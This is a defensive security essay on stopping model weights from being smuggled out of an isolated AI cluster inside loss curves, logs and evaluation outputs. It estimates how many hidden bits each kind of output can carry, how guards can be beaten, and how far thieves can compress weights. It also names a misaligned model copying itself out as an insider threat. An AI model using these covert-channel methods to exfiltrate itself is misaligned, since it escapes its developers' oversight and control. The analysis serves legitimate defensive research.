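# Detecting model weights hidden in research data that leaves a secure AI cluster

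## Research data leaving a cluster that holds model weights

Model weights are the billions or trillions of numbers in an AI model that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model. The weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, take up roughly one to ten terabytes. To guard against theft, a developer can keep the weights in an isolated cluster, a group of computers with no network connection except through controlled crossings. Researchers still need information from the cluster every working day, so the developer allows charts, logs and test results out. An attacker who controls software inside the cluster could hide pieces of the weights in that data.

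Stealing model weights is tempting because the thief pays to run the model but not to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the computing cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The thief also avoids any restrictions and monitoring that the developer applies to its customers.

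Weights are easier to isolate than a developer's other secrets because they can take up a terabyte, too much for anyone to memorize. RAND noted that a model's architecture, the structure that exists before training starts, is small enough for an engineer to remember. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) makes a similar point about research techniques, which are held in source code, documents and human expertise, and says people can convey some of them in a brief conversation. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argues that because weights are so large, a cap on total uploads might protect them even after an attacker has taken over the servers completely.

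RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand a more capable class of attacker. SL5 is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the world's most capable states. At this level, weights outside production use are kept on a completely isolated network, and transfer rules prevent even people with approved access from taking out large amounts of data. However, the benchmark requires "strict limitation" of external connections, not their complete absence. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

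Some data has to leave the cluster because people outside use it to make decisions. Suppose a hypothetical cluster stores a 1 TB model and has 1,000 training runs going at once. Each run produces a loss curve, a series of numbers that measure how wrong the model's predictions are during training, and a researcher who sees the curve jump may want to stop the run that afternoon. The software also writes logs, which are lines of text about settings, errors and progress. Evaluations produce scores and often the model's full answers. Other outputs include plots, and sample pictures if the model generates them. Any of these can serve as cover data, the legitimate output in which stolen bits may be hidden. The stolen bits are called hidden data.

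### One file's way through the outbound guard

The outbound guard is the trusted device or service that examines, changes, releases or blocks everything leaving the isolated cluster. Governments place similar devices, called cross-domain solutions, between networks of different classification. In a US Defense Department briefing, *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, Adam (2024) contrasts them with firewalls. A firewall connects networks at the same level of sensitivity and generally does not run on a trusted platform. A cross-domain solution connects networks at different levels, lets few services through, filters content at the application level and does not forward network packets.

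*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a catalogue of safeguards from the US standards institute NIST, describes in some detail what a guard should do. The relevant control is AC-4, "Information Flow Enforcement", which has enhancements numbered up to 32. Most of them concern cross-domain systems, and NIST warns that off-the-shelf commercial products generally lack these capabilities.

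Suppose run 412 in the example cluster produces a small file with two columns, training step and loss, and a plot of the loss curve. The guard first establishes where the files came from, under AC-4(17), and what they are, under AC-4(12). Because a file name is not enough to identify a file's type, the guard checks the syntax and meaning of the content against the format's specification. If the guard finds encrypted content, AC-4(4) requires it to decrypt the content, block it or end the session. NIST counts any encoding that the filters do not recognize as encrypted. AC-4(5) limits files embedded in other files and prohibits nesting deeper than the inspection tools can follow.

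The guard then parses the material under AC-4(13), splitting it into parts that separate rules can address, such as the header, column names, values and metadata. Under AC-4(24), it converts the values to its own internal format and generates a new file from them. This removes odd spacing, stray comments and unused header space, because the guard never copies the original bytes. NIST counts this conversion among the most effective ways to stop malicious attacks and "large classes of data exfiltration".

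Filters then test what is left. AC-4(8) covers file lengths, field sizes, value ranges and hidden content. AC-4(14) is stricter and requires fully enumerated formats that restrict both structure and content. For the loss file, a rule might allow at most 10,000 rows and only losses between 0 and 20. AC-4(15) adds a search for information that policy forbids. The picture is harder to filter because images, which NIST classes as unstructured data, offer little that a rule can check.

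The guard may also transform the content. AC-4(23) provides for masking, altering or removing material unfit for release, such as the names of internal machines. AC-4(25), on data sanitization, explicitly lists steganography as something to minimize, but its discussion describes only the destruction of data on storage devices and gives no method for cleaning a file in transit.

Human review, AC-4(9), is used when a fully automated decision is impossible, or as a complement to the filters. The guard then releases the file or, under AC-4(31), prevents failed content from crossing. AC-4(26) requires a record of each filter's actions and results. The order of the steps partly depends on local policy, and AC-4(29) requires an orchestration engine to ensure that the filters finish without errors and in the order the organization has set. AC-4(28) requires the filters to run in a single sequence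 so that no file can bypass one of them, and AC-4(27) requires independent filters for each data type, such as two JPEG filters built on different vendors' libraries.

These controls can all work perfectly and still let hidden data through. Losses of 2.3471 and 2.3479 are both numbers in the allowed range and plausible for run 412. The guard can confirm that either is permissible, but none of these checks reveals which one the training run produced. If an attacker chose the value to encode hidden data, the guard reproduces it when it regenerates the file. Structural controls remove data hidden where no data should be, but an attacker can still hide data in the legitimate values.

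A one-way link, often called a data diode, does not help much either. It uses hardware to let data travel in only one direction, and NIST covers it in AC-4(7). In the use NIST describes, data can enter the sensitive network but cannot leave it, whereas research data has to leave. A diode pointed outward still keeps outsiders from sending commands in and keeps an attacker inside from getting confirmation that a file arrived. But it does not examine the data it lets out, so it would not stop stolen weights hidden in that data.

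The US government also regulates how vendors build and test guards, through National Security Agency rules called Raise the Bar. According to NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*, the rules should apply to all cross-domain solutions that protect US classified information or are sold for export. Adam describes yearly updates in response to new threats and known flaws, laboratory tests of every device feature whether or not the customer plans to use it, and further tests on site. Building a new system takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars. He also warns agencies that a guard needs continued attention after installation. The detailed requirements are on restricted government sites, so outsiders cannot check how far they address steganography. The rules do not by default cover a private AI developer protecting its own commercial model, though the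 developer could buy a product that meets them.

### The attacker inside and the receiver outside

The attacker already controls software in the isolated cluster and can read the weights. The attacker may be an insider (an employee who abuses legitimate access), an implant (malicious code or hardware that arrived through a supplier or a break-in), or the model itself, if it acts against its developer's wishes and has some influence over the outputs.

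RAND listed 38 ways to try to steal model weights, including digital access to air-gapped networks, and the experts it interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard that builds on RAND's fifth security level, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) plan for operations comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years with up to $1 billion. They also treat a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out as a distinct form of insider threat, although the draft contains no measures specific to it.

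Within the guard's rules, this attacker can set the content of any outgoing file and decide when to send it. It is prudent to assume that the attacker also knows the rules. A receiver outside the cluster gets what the guard releases. The receiver could be a colleague, a compromised laptop or, if a plot is published in a paper, anyone. The attacker and receiver may have agreed on a secret key beforehand, and they don't need a link back into the cluster.

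We assume that the guard does what its designers specified and that the attacker cannot alter it. This is a large assumption. Adam calls cross-domain systems high-value targets and lists supply-chain attacks and malicious administrators among the threats to them. If an attacker takes control of the guard, its rules offer the developer little protection. Smuggled drives, radio emissions from the hardware and theft through a public chat service are also real dangers, but they need other defenses.

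### Hidden messages and the confinement problem

Steganography means hiding a message inside data that looks ordinary. If two friends agree that a postcard opening with "Dear" means yes and one opening with "Hello" means no, the mail carrier sees only a greeting. Encryption, by contrast, hides a message's contents but not its existence.

A covert channel is any way of passing information that the system's designers did not intend for communication. For example, a program can send one bit by finishing before noon to signal yes or after noon to signal no, even if none of the files it writes contain hidden data.

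Entropy is the average number of bits needed to describe an output, given what the observer already knows. For outcomes with probabilities *p*, it is H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy. A toss of a coin that lands heads 99% of the time has about 0.08 bits, because the observer can nearly always guess the result.

Capacity is the maximum amount of hidden data that a given output or channel can carry, measured in bits or bits per second. A status field with four permitted values can carry log₂ 4 = 2 bits each time it leaves the cluster, or 48 bits a day if it leaves every hour.

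A field's entropy can be far below its capacity. Suppose that, without an attacker, the status field reads "normal" 97 percent of the time and takes each of its other three values 1 percent of the time, independently from hour to hour, which gives it an entropy of about 0.24 bits. An attacker who isn't worried about detection can use all four values equally often and send the full 2 bits per reading, while one who has to reproduce the normal frequencies exactly can send at most 0.24 bits on average. In this case, even a perfect statistical detector would therefore only reduce the leak by a factor of about eight.

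Lampson (1973) posed the general problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asking how a customer could run someone else's program on private data and be sure that it would not leak the data to the program's owner. He sorted the possible leaks into storage that an outsider can later read, legitimate channels such as the bill for the service, and covert channels such as the program's effect on the machine's load. He also recognized that noise does not close a covert channel, because the right coding can send information reliably through any nonzero effect, however small, although the rate may be very low.

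A loss curve can leak data in much the same way as the bill in Lampson's confinement problem. Someone outside has to receive it, and the untrusted program influences what it contains. Total isolation would solve the problem, but Lampson called that rule "quite impractical". He also required a confined program to keep no memory between calls, which a training cluster cannot do because the weights have to persist for weeks or months. A thief can therefore take them a little at a time.

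Two of his remedies fit the cluster better. In the first, which he called masking, the customer determines everything that enters the channel. To mask the bill, the vendor publishes the pricing rules and the customer, or a trusted intermediary, works out the amount independently. The equivalent for run 412 would be a guard that could work out independently what the loss curve should be. The second, easier remedy is to accept some leakage and limit its size. Lampson estimated that a suitably restricted bill could carry only "a few bits or tens of bits". That may be too much for a short secret such as a password. But a terabyte is eight trillion bits, so at thirty bits a bill the thief would need some 270 billion bills.

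### The SL5 Standard and its hard cap

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues applies this reasoning to AI developers. It is an overlay on the NIST catalogue from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025 that works with security staff from the leading laboratories. The overlay is meant to let developers reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

Its architecture has an inner and an outer zone. The outer zone, the SL5 Network, may span several offices and data centers and has no connection to external networks. It contains the Weight Enclaves, which hold the protected weights and every system that needs direct access to them for training or running the model. Each enclave stays within one facility and runs only tested and signed code. An enclave is therefore an isolated cluster in the sense used here, but data leaving it arrives on another closed network, which people can reach only from secured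 rooms. An attacker who receives stolen data there still has to get it past a second barrier. If researchers instead view their loss curves on ordinary office laptops, the outbound guard is the only barrier.

For the enclave's boundary, the draft builds on a second NIST control, SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration". The catalogue's discussion of this control lists nine techniques without ranking them, including adherence to protocol formats and monitoring for steganography. Thiergart and colleagues give priority to a physical limit on outbound bandwidth, enforced in hardware, which they call the "hard cap that bounds exfiltration risk even if other mechanisms are bypassed". They supplement it with steganography monitoring, bandwidth accounting and traffic pattern analysis. Their approach requires the model to be much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and they call for alternative controls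 where it is not. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media, which a network cap does not cover, so the drives need their own safeguards.

The standard's *Open Questions* page lists the specific bandwidth limits as unresolved, to be calibrated to model size and threat model. At one megabit per second, an attacker with the whole link could extract the example cluster's terabyte in about 93 days. At one kilobit per second it would take roughly 250 years, but 1,000 training runs would then have to share a thousand bits a second for all their legitimate reporting. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others considered them ineffective and severely harmful to legitimate use. At least one developer, Anthropic, lists egress bandwidth controls among the measures that protect its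 weights under its ASL-3 standard, which addresses non-state attackers.

### Detecting hidden data or limiting what can leave

Two strategies remain for leaks that stay below the developer's chosen cap. One is to find the hidden data and stop the sender. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a detection scheme for a language model's answers and sorts leaks by speed. The fastest finish before any person can step in, for example when 10,000 compromised servers each send out one ten-thousandth of the model. Others run for days or longer, which gives a detector time to work, and extremely slow ones may not matter economically to either side. A detector also needs a low false-positive rate, which is the share of innocent outputs that it flags. If each of the 1,000 runs sends one file an hour, a rate of 1 percent means 240 false alarms a day.

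The other strategy assumes that detection fails. The developer fixes the format of each output in advance, including its fields, value ranges, precision and frequency, and the guard enforces it. The developer then calculates the leakage budget, which is the total number of bits that all permitted outputs could carry out over a stated period if the attacker chose every bit. If this budget is small enough compared with the size of the weights, even an undetected thief gets too little to use. The drawback is that researchers lose any detail the formats leave out.

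## How much data a thief needs to take out

How small a leakage budget must be depends on how large the model is and how much a thief can shrink it before sending it out.

### The case for capping uploads

In a February 2024 Redwood Research post on upload limits, Ryan Greenblatt argues that a cap can stop even an attacker who controls every server if the total data leaving over the model's whole working life is smaller than the weights. A looser cap still helps, because the attacker then has to take over a large share of the outgoing traffic for a long time without anyone noticing.

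The argument depends on how much data legitimately has to leave, compared with the size of the model. Greenblatt had in mind a company that sells a model's answers, so most of the outflow is generated text. He started from Chinchilla scaling, a rule of thumb under which developers train a model on about 20 tokens per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights). He reasoned that if a lab's best model processed vastly more tokens in use than in training, the lab would do better to spend the money on training a better model. He therefore expected the model to process at most 10 or 100 times as many tokens in use as in training, and perhaps fewer than in training. Most of the tokens processed in use are prompts, which don't have to leave. He concluded that the number of generated tokens might be similar to the number of parameters, but his upper bound works out to 2,000 tokens per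 parameter, including prompts. He called the ratio of generated tokens to parameters the main source of uncertainty in the proposal.

Greenblatt gave about a 25% chance that a cap could cheaply prevent all theft that doesn't involve a physical break-in. He gave about a 60% chance to the weaker claim that restricting uploads and compressing the model's answers would be a useful line of defense.

A research cluster should have a better ratio than the business he described, because it has no customers to serve. If the guard lets 1 GB a day out of the example cluster, each of the 1,000 runs gets 1 MB, enough for a loss file and a modest log but not many pictures. The hardware cap that Thiergart and colleagues propose depends on the same ratio. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that text generally compresses better than weights do, so a company that sells answers can tighten its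 cap by compressing them.

Anthropic's bandwidth controls are less strict. *Activating ASL3 protections*, published in May 2025, describes them as preliminary. Anthropic hoped eventually to set limits so low that a thief would find it very difficult to finish stealing the weights before being caught. Such limits give detection time to work, but they don't guarantee that the lifetime total of outgoing data stays below the size of the model. Anthropic also found that setting the limits forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems.

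### Calculating the time to theft

The time a theft takes is

T = S / (k × R × f)

where T is the number of days, S is the size of the model as stored, and k is the compression factor, meaning how many times smaller the thief can make it. R is the outflow that the guard permits per day, and f is the fraction of that outflow that carries hidden data. The formula is a version of one that Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, applied to a public chat service. In their version, the outflow is the data sent to each user multiplied by the number of accounts the attacker controls.

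The table below assumes a cap of 1 GB a day and f = 1, meaning that every permitted byte carries stolen data. The compression factors of 16 and 100 are the ends of the range Brown and colleagues give.

| Compression factor | 1 TB model | 5 TB model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 days | 5,000 days |
| 16 | 62.5 days | 312.5 days |
| 100 | 10 days | 50 days |

A thief who used the whole outflow would leave the researchers with no real data, and they would notice. Brown and colleagues assumed that f is at most 0.1, based on work on hiding messages in text that achieved up to 5 hidden bits per English word, with each word taking up about 40 bits. At f = 0.1, every time in the table is ten times longer, and stealing an uncompressed 1 TB model takes 27 years.

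The amount of data allowed out can matter more than compression. Brown and colleagues considered a model with 1.8 trillion parameters and an attacker with 200,000 accounts. By their figures, if each account receives ten pages of text a day, stealing the weights takes about 6,000 days without compression and 188 days with 32-fold compression. One picture per account per day raises the outflow about fiftyfold, which cuts the time to 118 days without compression and less than four days with it.

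Brown and colleagues also calculated the chance that the thief finishes undetected. If the defender has a fixed probability p of noticing the theft on any given day, the chance is (1 − p)^T for a theft that takes T days. With p set at 0.1%, as in their model, a thief would complete a 1,000-day theft about 37% of the time and a 62.5-day theft 94% of the time. If the defender can raise p to 1%, the thief has roughly a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting 1,000 days and a 53% chance of lasting 62.5. They acknowledge that their model leaves out the likelihood that a thief who takes more each day is easier to catch.

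### How far a thief can compress the weights

Greenblatt expected attackers to compress the weights by "some constant factor" but didn't estimate the factor. Developers already shrink models through quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits than the usual 16. A company running the compressed model needs it to be fast and accurate straight away, and according to Brown and colleagues this had limited high-quality compression to about a factor of four. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later by training it further on public data. The repair costs far less than training a model from scratch, and the thief only has to do it once.

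Brown and colleagues tested this on two small open models from Alibaba's Qwen family. They compressed each model to several sizes, rebuilt it, trained it briefly and gave it MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where random guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Bits per weight | Compression from 16 bits | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | None | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 7.9× | 55.5 |
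| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 13.9× | 54.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 27.6× | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | None | 70.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5.3× | 65.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7.1× | 61.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.52 | 10.5× | 48.5 |

The claim of 16-fold compression comes from the smaller model at 1.15 bits, which is closer to 14-fold. The model scored only 1.6 points lower on the test, but it got noticeably worse at predicting ordinary web text, with its loss rising from 3.28 to 3.69. The repair took a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the original training data.

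The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points even though it was compressed less. But it had only 50 million tokens of repair training, a twentieth of what the smaller model had, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a thief who trained it for longer would have recovered the loss.

The evidence for 100-fold compression is weaker still. Brown and colleagues compressed Llama-3-70B, a model from Meta, to 0.1 bits per weight, a factor of 160, and found that the rebuilt weights stayed numerically close to the originals. They lacked the resources to run full evaluations of the rebuilt model, so we can't tell from this work whether it could still do anything useful. They also found that larger models in one family compressed with less error, which is a reason not to dismiss the figure. An earlier workshop version by Brown and Mazeika, *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration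 Attacks?*, claimed no more than a factor of 16.

Work on models that must run in compressed form gives some support to the lower figure. *Learning Grouped Lattice Vector Quantizers for Low-Bit LLM Compression* (2025) reports results for Llama-2 models compressed 16-fold, to 1 bit per weight. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, was 7.83 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 6.11 for the 70-billion-parameter model. But *BiSCo-LLM* (2026) describes compression to 2 bits or fewer as substantially harder than compression to 3 or 4. A developer setting a cap could reasonably treat 16-fold compression as achievable and 100-fold as a safety margin.

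### Making stolen weights harder to use

Brown and colleagues also tried three defenses that alter the weights. For one, they trained a model so that its weights were less correlated and therefore harder to compress. This made the compressed weights only 3 to 10% larger, which would stretch a 62.5-day theft to 69 days at most.

Another defense, which Greenblatt had also recommended, regularly rearranges the weights in ways that leave the model's behavior unchanged, so pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. But an attacker inside the cluster can convert each piece to a standard arrangement before sending it. Brown and colleagues did this for one layer and got it working again with little training, although relearning all the layers at once was much harder. They concluded that rearrangement is not enough by itself.

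They preferred forensic watermarks, which are small changes to the weights that record where and when a particular copy existed. Adding a 128-bit mark to one layer took a tenth of a second, and they could still read it without error after further training on 1.2 million tokens. They didn't test whether a thief could remove it deliberately. A watermark also doesn't slow the theft, and the developer can read it only after obtaining the stolen weights, which may never happen if a government runs the model in secret.

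### The size of current models

Developers of closed models seldom publish exact sizes. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic refers only to "multi-terabyte model weights." Open-weight models, which anyone can download, provide firmer figures. According to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 in July, and Alibaba previewed the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8. The evaluator Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third overall at the time, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

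These figures support a range of one to ten terabytes and show that weights have grown more slowly than Greenblatt assumed. His worked example put GPT-4 at about 1 TB compressed and projected 100 TB for GPT-6. If frontier models are nearer the low end, developers need tighter caps than his example suggested.

How much a thief can compress the weights also depends on how many bits each weight already uses. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 4-bit weights, so the model takes up about 1.4 TB rather than the 5.6 TB it would need at 16 bits. Reducing the weights to 1.15 bits each would shrink the model only another 3.5 times, to about 400 GB, which would take 400 days to steal at 1 GB a day. The compression factor in the formula therefore has to be calculated from the precision at which the weights are stored. The example cluster's 1 TB could be 500 billion parameters at 16 bits or 2 trillion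 at 4 bits. At 1.15 bits per weight, a thief would have to take out 72 GB in the first case and 288 GB in the second.

### When a stolen model is out of date

If a theft takes long enough, the stolen model will be worth little by the time it is complete. RAND reports that from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance about every eight months. If that continued through a 1,000-day theft, a rival could train an equally good model at the end with about a seventeenth of the computing power needed at the start. Over a 62.5-day theft, the computing power needed would fall by only about a sixth, so the theft would still be worthwhile.

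Free models can reduce the value of stolen weights even sooner. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use on June 9, 2026, and Moonshot AI released Kimi K3's weights seven weeks later. In Moonshot's own comparison, K3 scored 67.5 on the coding test DeepSWE and Fable 5 scored 70.0. The gap was wider on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, where K3 scored 43.5 without tools and Fable 5 scored 53.3. The comparison may understate Fable 5's lead, because on some tests Fable 5 triggered a fallback that may have lowered its scores. Someone who began stealing Fable 5 on launch day and needed 62.5 days would have finished after a fairly close substitute was free to download.

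But a thief inside the research cluster can take a model before it launches, because the weights are there from the start of training. Some models never go on sale at all. Thiergart and colleagues expect more of a frontier model's value to come from research inside the company, which makes unreleased models more attractive targets. A model's age also matters less to someone who wants it for a specific harmful purpose. A model that can help build a weapon this year can still do so when better models exist, although stealing it gains little once an open model can do the same.

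How long a theft must take to be harmless therefore depends on what the developer is worried about. For commercial rivalry, a cap on outgoing data that makes the theft take several years is probably enough. A developer worried about misuse would want the theft to take much longer, or to remain incomplete for as long as the cluster operates.

### Secrets too small for a cap to protect

Sometimes the valuable part of a model is a small addition to weights the thief already has. One such addition is an adapter, a set of extra numbers that changes how a model behaves without changing its original weights. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that adapters with 0.27 to 0.49% as many parameters as the model matched the accuracy of a fully retrained version on two sets of mathematics problems. For a 1 TB model, an adapter of that relative size at the same precision would be roughly 3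 to 5 GB, which would take three to five days to send out uncompressed at 1 GB a day.

Adapters can be smaller still. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) cites earlier work in which about a million parameters were enough, and presents a method that can use as few as one. A million parameters at 16 bits each take up 2 MB, which the example cluster's allowance would let through in under three minutes. An adapter is useless without its base model, so the danger is greatest when a company has built on open weights or a thief already has an earlier version. The mathematics results also don't show that such a small adapter could capture everything a frontier developer does after initial training.

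Encryption keys are even smaller, with a typical 256-bit key taking up 32 bytes. A thief who had copied one of the encrypted drives used for large transfers would need only the key to read a terabyte of weights, and no practical cap on research data could stop 32 bytes from leaving. Keys therefore need another kind of protection. Thiergart and colleagues call for AI chips to hold their keys in a dedicated component that the host computer cannot read.

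Research ideas vary more in size. RAND describes some that fit into a few lines of pseudocode and others that take tens of thousands of lines of code, which is only a few megabytes. It found no strong link between an idea's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. The attention mechanism behind modern language models, for instance, is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Unlike stolen weights, a stolen idea doesn't provide a working model, but a rival with enough computing power and skilled staff can use it in every model it trains afterwards. RAND's main remedy is to divide such knowledge among separate teams and systems, so that few people or machines hold all of it.

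## How much hidden data loss curves, logs, evaluation outputs and images can hold

Based on work with text, Brown and colleagues assumed that at most a tenth of the outflow could carry hidden data. Research data also includes numbers and images, for which the fraction can be several times larger.

As with the hourly status field, an attacker can use an output's full capacity if the files only have to satisfy the guard's format rules. If the files must also look statistically like honest ones, the attacker can hide only as many bits as the output's entropy. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proves this entropy limit by contradiction. If an output with 100 bits of entropy could reliably carry 101 random bits, anyone could compress 101 random bits into 100, which Shannon's source coding theorem rules out.

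### Loss curves and other training metrics

A loss file lists step numbers and losses, usually next to other metrics such as the size of each layer's weight adjustments. The step numbers are entirely predictable. Software commonly stores each metric as a 32-bit floating-point number, a binary form of scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, eight give the exponent (a power of two) and 23 give the fraction, which holds the digits. A loss of 2.5, for example, is 1.25 × 2¹. Between 2 and 4, neighboring numbers in this format are 0.00000024 apart.

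Someone who has seen the last few losses can guess the sign, the exponent and the first digits of the next one. The remaining digits depend on which text the model trained on in that step, so they look like noise to an outsider. *Bitwise efficiency in chaotic models* shows the same pattern in a simple simulated system, where many exponent bits never change while the fraction bits flip often and seemingly at random.

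Daniels, D'Ambrosia and colleagues (2026), in *The Entropy of Floating Point Numbers*, give a formula that turns the size of the noise into bits:

H ≈ h(X) − E[log₂ Δ(X)]

Here h(X) is the differential entropy, which measures how widely the quantity varies before rounding, Δ(X) is the gap between neighboring floating-point numbers, and E denotes an average. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, h(X) is about log₂(4.13σ). If a loss near 2.5 varies unpredictably with a standard deviation of 0.01, h(X) is −4.6 and log₂ Δ is −22, so the entropy is about 17 of the 32 bits. With a tenth of the noise, it would still be about 14 bits. Daniels and colleagues also prove that multiplying the quantity by a constant leaves the entropy almost unchanged, so a developer can't reduce the leak by reporting losses in different units.

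Range limits hardly help either. The guard's rule for run 412 allowed only losses between 0 and 20, but about 1.1 billion different 32-bit numbers lie in that range. An attacker who ignores statistical detection can still hide 30 bits in each 32-bit loss.

*Compressing atmospheric data into its real information content* (Klöwer, Razinger and colleagues, 2021) examined how many of these digits are needed in weather data. It compared each bit of a measurement with the same bit at neighboring points on the map, and classed the bit's content as false information where the two were statistically independent. Most of the variables held less than 7 bits of real information per value. For water vapor, keeping only 7 fraction bits preserved 99% of the information, and the noisy bits at the end had stopped the files from compressing well.

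Klöwer and colleagues developed their method for weather data, and they warn that it is unsuitable when seemingly random data contains something valuable. An engineer checking that two training runs match exactly needs every bit, but for most other purposes 7 fraction bits seem to be enough. They record a loss near 2.5 in increments of about 0.016, which is close to the size of the noise in this example. A researcher comparing two runs whose losses differ by 0.005 would average over many training steps anyway, and averages of the rounded values would also show the difference.

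Seven of the 23 fraction bits in each value are useful, and the other 16 are noise. Suppose each of the 1,000 runs in the example cluster logs 1,000 values every ten seconds. At 4 bytes per value, that is 4 MB every ten seconds, or 34.6 GB a day. Half of it, 17.3 GB, consists of noise bits that hardly any reader uses. The 1 TB model takes up 62.5 GB when compressed 16-fold, so someone could smuggle it out in the noise bits alone in 3.6 days.

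The loss itself accounts for very little of this. If each run reported only its loss every ten seconds, the whole cluster would send 34.6 MB a day, and carrying 62.5 GB in the noise digits would take almost ten years. The rest comes from the other 999 values, most of which researchers look at only when something has gone wrong.

### How much real training runs log

Guidance from companies that make experiment-tracking software gives a rough check on these volumes. Weights & Biases, whose software records and charts training runs, recommends logging no more than 100,000 values a minute. One run in the example is within that figure at 6,000 a minute, but all 1,000 together log six million. Comet, a competitor, sets a stricter limit in its *limits and performance*. It allows 12,000 metric values a minute, enough for two such runs, to stop any one user from overloading the platform.

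The example's logging rate is therefore reasonable for a single run but high for 1,000 runs sharing one commercial service. An isolated cluster would not use such a service, though. Weights & Biases applies its recommendations only to its shared cloud, and a developer that hosts its own tracking software can log as much as its hardware allows. If the example cluster logged only 100,000 values a minute in total, the noise digits would take about 217 days to carry 62.5 GB.

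Advice meant to keep charts fast can also reduce the capacity for hidden data. SwanLab's *limit and performance*, the guidance for another tracking tool, recommends fewer than 50,000 data points per metric, which a metric logged every ten seconds passes in under six days. Weights & Biases' *Best Practices for Logging data for Foundational Model Builders* notes that its users commonly log less important metrics only every 100 steps. If a step takes ten seconds and researchers need only 10 of the 1,000 values at every step, logging the rest every 100 steps cuts the example cluster's outflow about fiftyfold, to 0.69 GB a day. The noise digits would then take about 180 days to carry the compressed model.

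But none of this guidance is a security limit. The same advice to model builders gives a maximum of 10 MB per step. If all 1,000 runs logged that much every ten seconds, they would produce 1 GB per second, enough for 62.5 GB to leave in about a minute.

### Logs

Most of a log is repetitive. The software uses a fixed set of messages, such as a notice that it has saved a copy of the model, and fills in a few blanks each time. An observer who knows the software can predict the wording, so almost all of the entropy is in the blanks.

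Some of the logged values are predictable too. AMD's *Logging and experiment tracking*, part of its documentation for training models on its chips, lists what a run can record. The list includes the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, and the number of processors in use. Engineers normally fix both in the run's settings, so someone with the settings can work them out. The list also includes timers and memory use, which vary with the state of the hardware. By default, AMD's software records the learning rate at every step but not timers or memory use.

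The worst fields for hidden data are those that nobody can check afterwards. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) design a gateway to help inspectors verify compliance with possible AI treaties. They list precise timestamps, nonces (random numbers meant for a single use), chip temperatures, fan speeds and power readings as unverifiable data. Rerunning a computation can reproduce its result but not the chip's temperature at the time. Their gateway doesn't remove such data from message contents, and they leave it to the treaty's rules to limit how much may leave the cluster.

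A hypothetical log line of 200 characters shows how the bits add up:

| Field | Unpredictable bits |
|---|---|
| Random identifier in the common UUID format | 122 |
| Time in microseconds, if the observer can guess the second | 20 |
| Power reading to 0.01 watt, within a range of 100 watts | 13 |
| Temperature in whole degrees, within a range of 16 | 4 |
| Total | 159 |

These figures are upper limits because they assume that every value in the range is equally likely. They total about 20 bytes, a tenth of the line. If each of the 1,000 runs writes one such line a second, the cluster produces 17.3 GB of logs a day, of which 1.7 GB is unpredictable. Hiding 62.5 GB in the unpredictable part would take 36 days.

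The random identifier accounts for three quarters of the unpredictable bits. Telling 1,000 runs apart takes only 10 bits, and a plain line counter is entirely predictable. Without the random identifier, hiding 62.5 GB in these logs would take about 156 days.

Real logs vary widely in how much unpredictable data they contain, so a developer would have to measure its own. Compressing a day of logs from a trusted system gives a rough upper limit on that amount, because no compressor can on average make data smaller than its entropy. If the logs shrink to a tenth of their size, at most about a tenth of their bits are unpredictable.

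Error messages are free text with no fixed wording, because they may quote whatever input caused the error. If the guard requires only printable characters, an attacker can put about 1,300 bits in a 200-character line, eight times the honest line's spare capacity.

### Evaluation outputs

Suppose that every six hours, researchers run a 1,000-question evaluation on each of the 1,000 models in training. They can export each result from the cluster as a total score, as a pass or fail for each question, or as the full text of every answer.

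A total score has 1,001 possible values, so it can carry about 10 bits. A day's scores can carry 5 KB in total, so leaking 62.5 GB would take about 34,000 years. This assumes the guard accepts only a whole number of correct answers. If it accepts any 32-bit number between 0 and 1, each score can carry 30 bits, but the leak would still take more than 11,000 years. Reporting a pass or fail for each question carries at most 1 bit per question, or 0.5 MB a day, which reduces the time to about 340 years.

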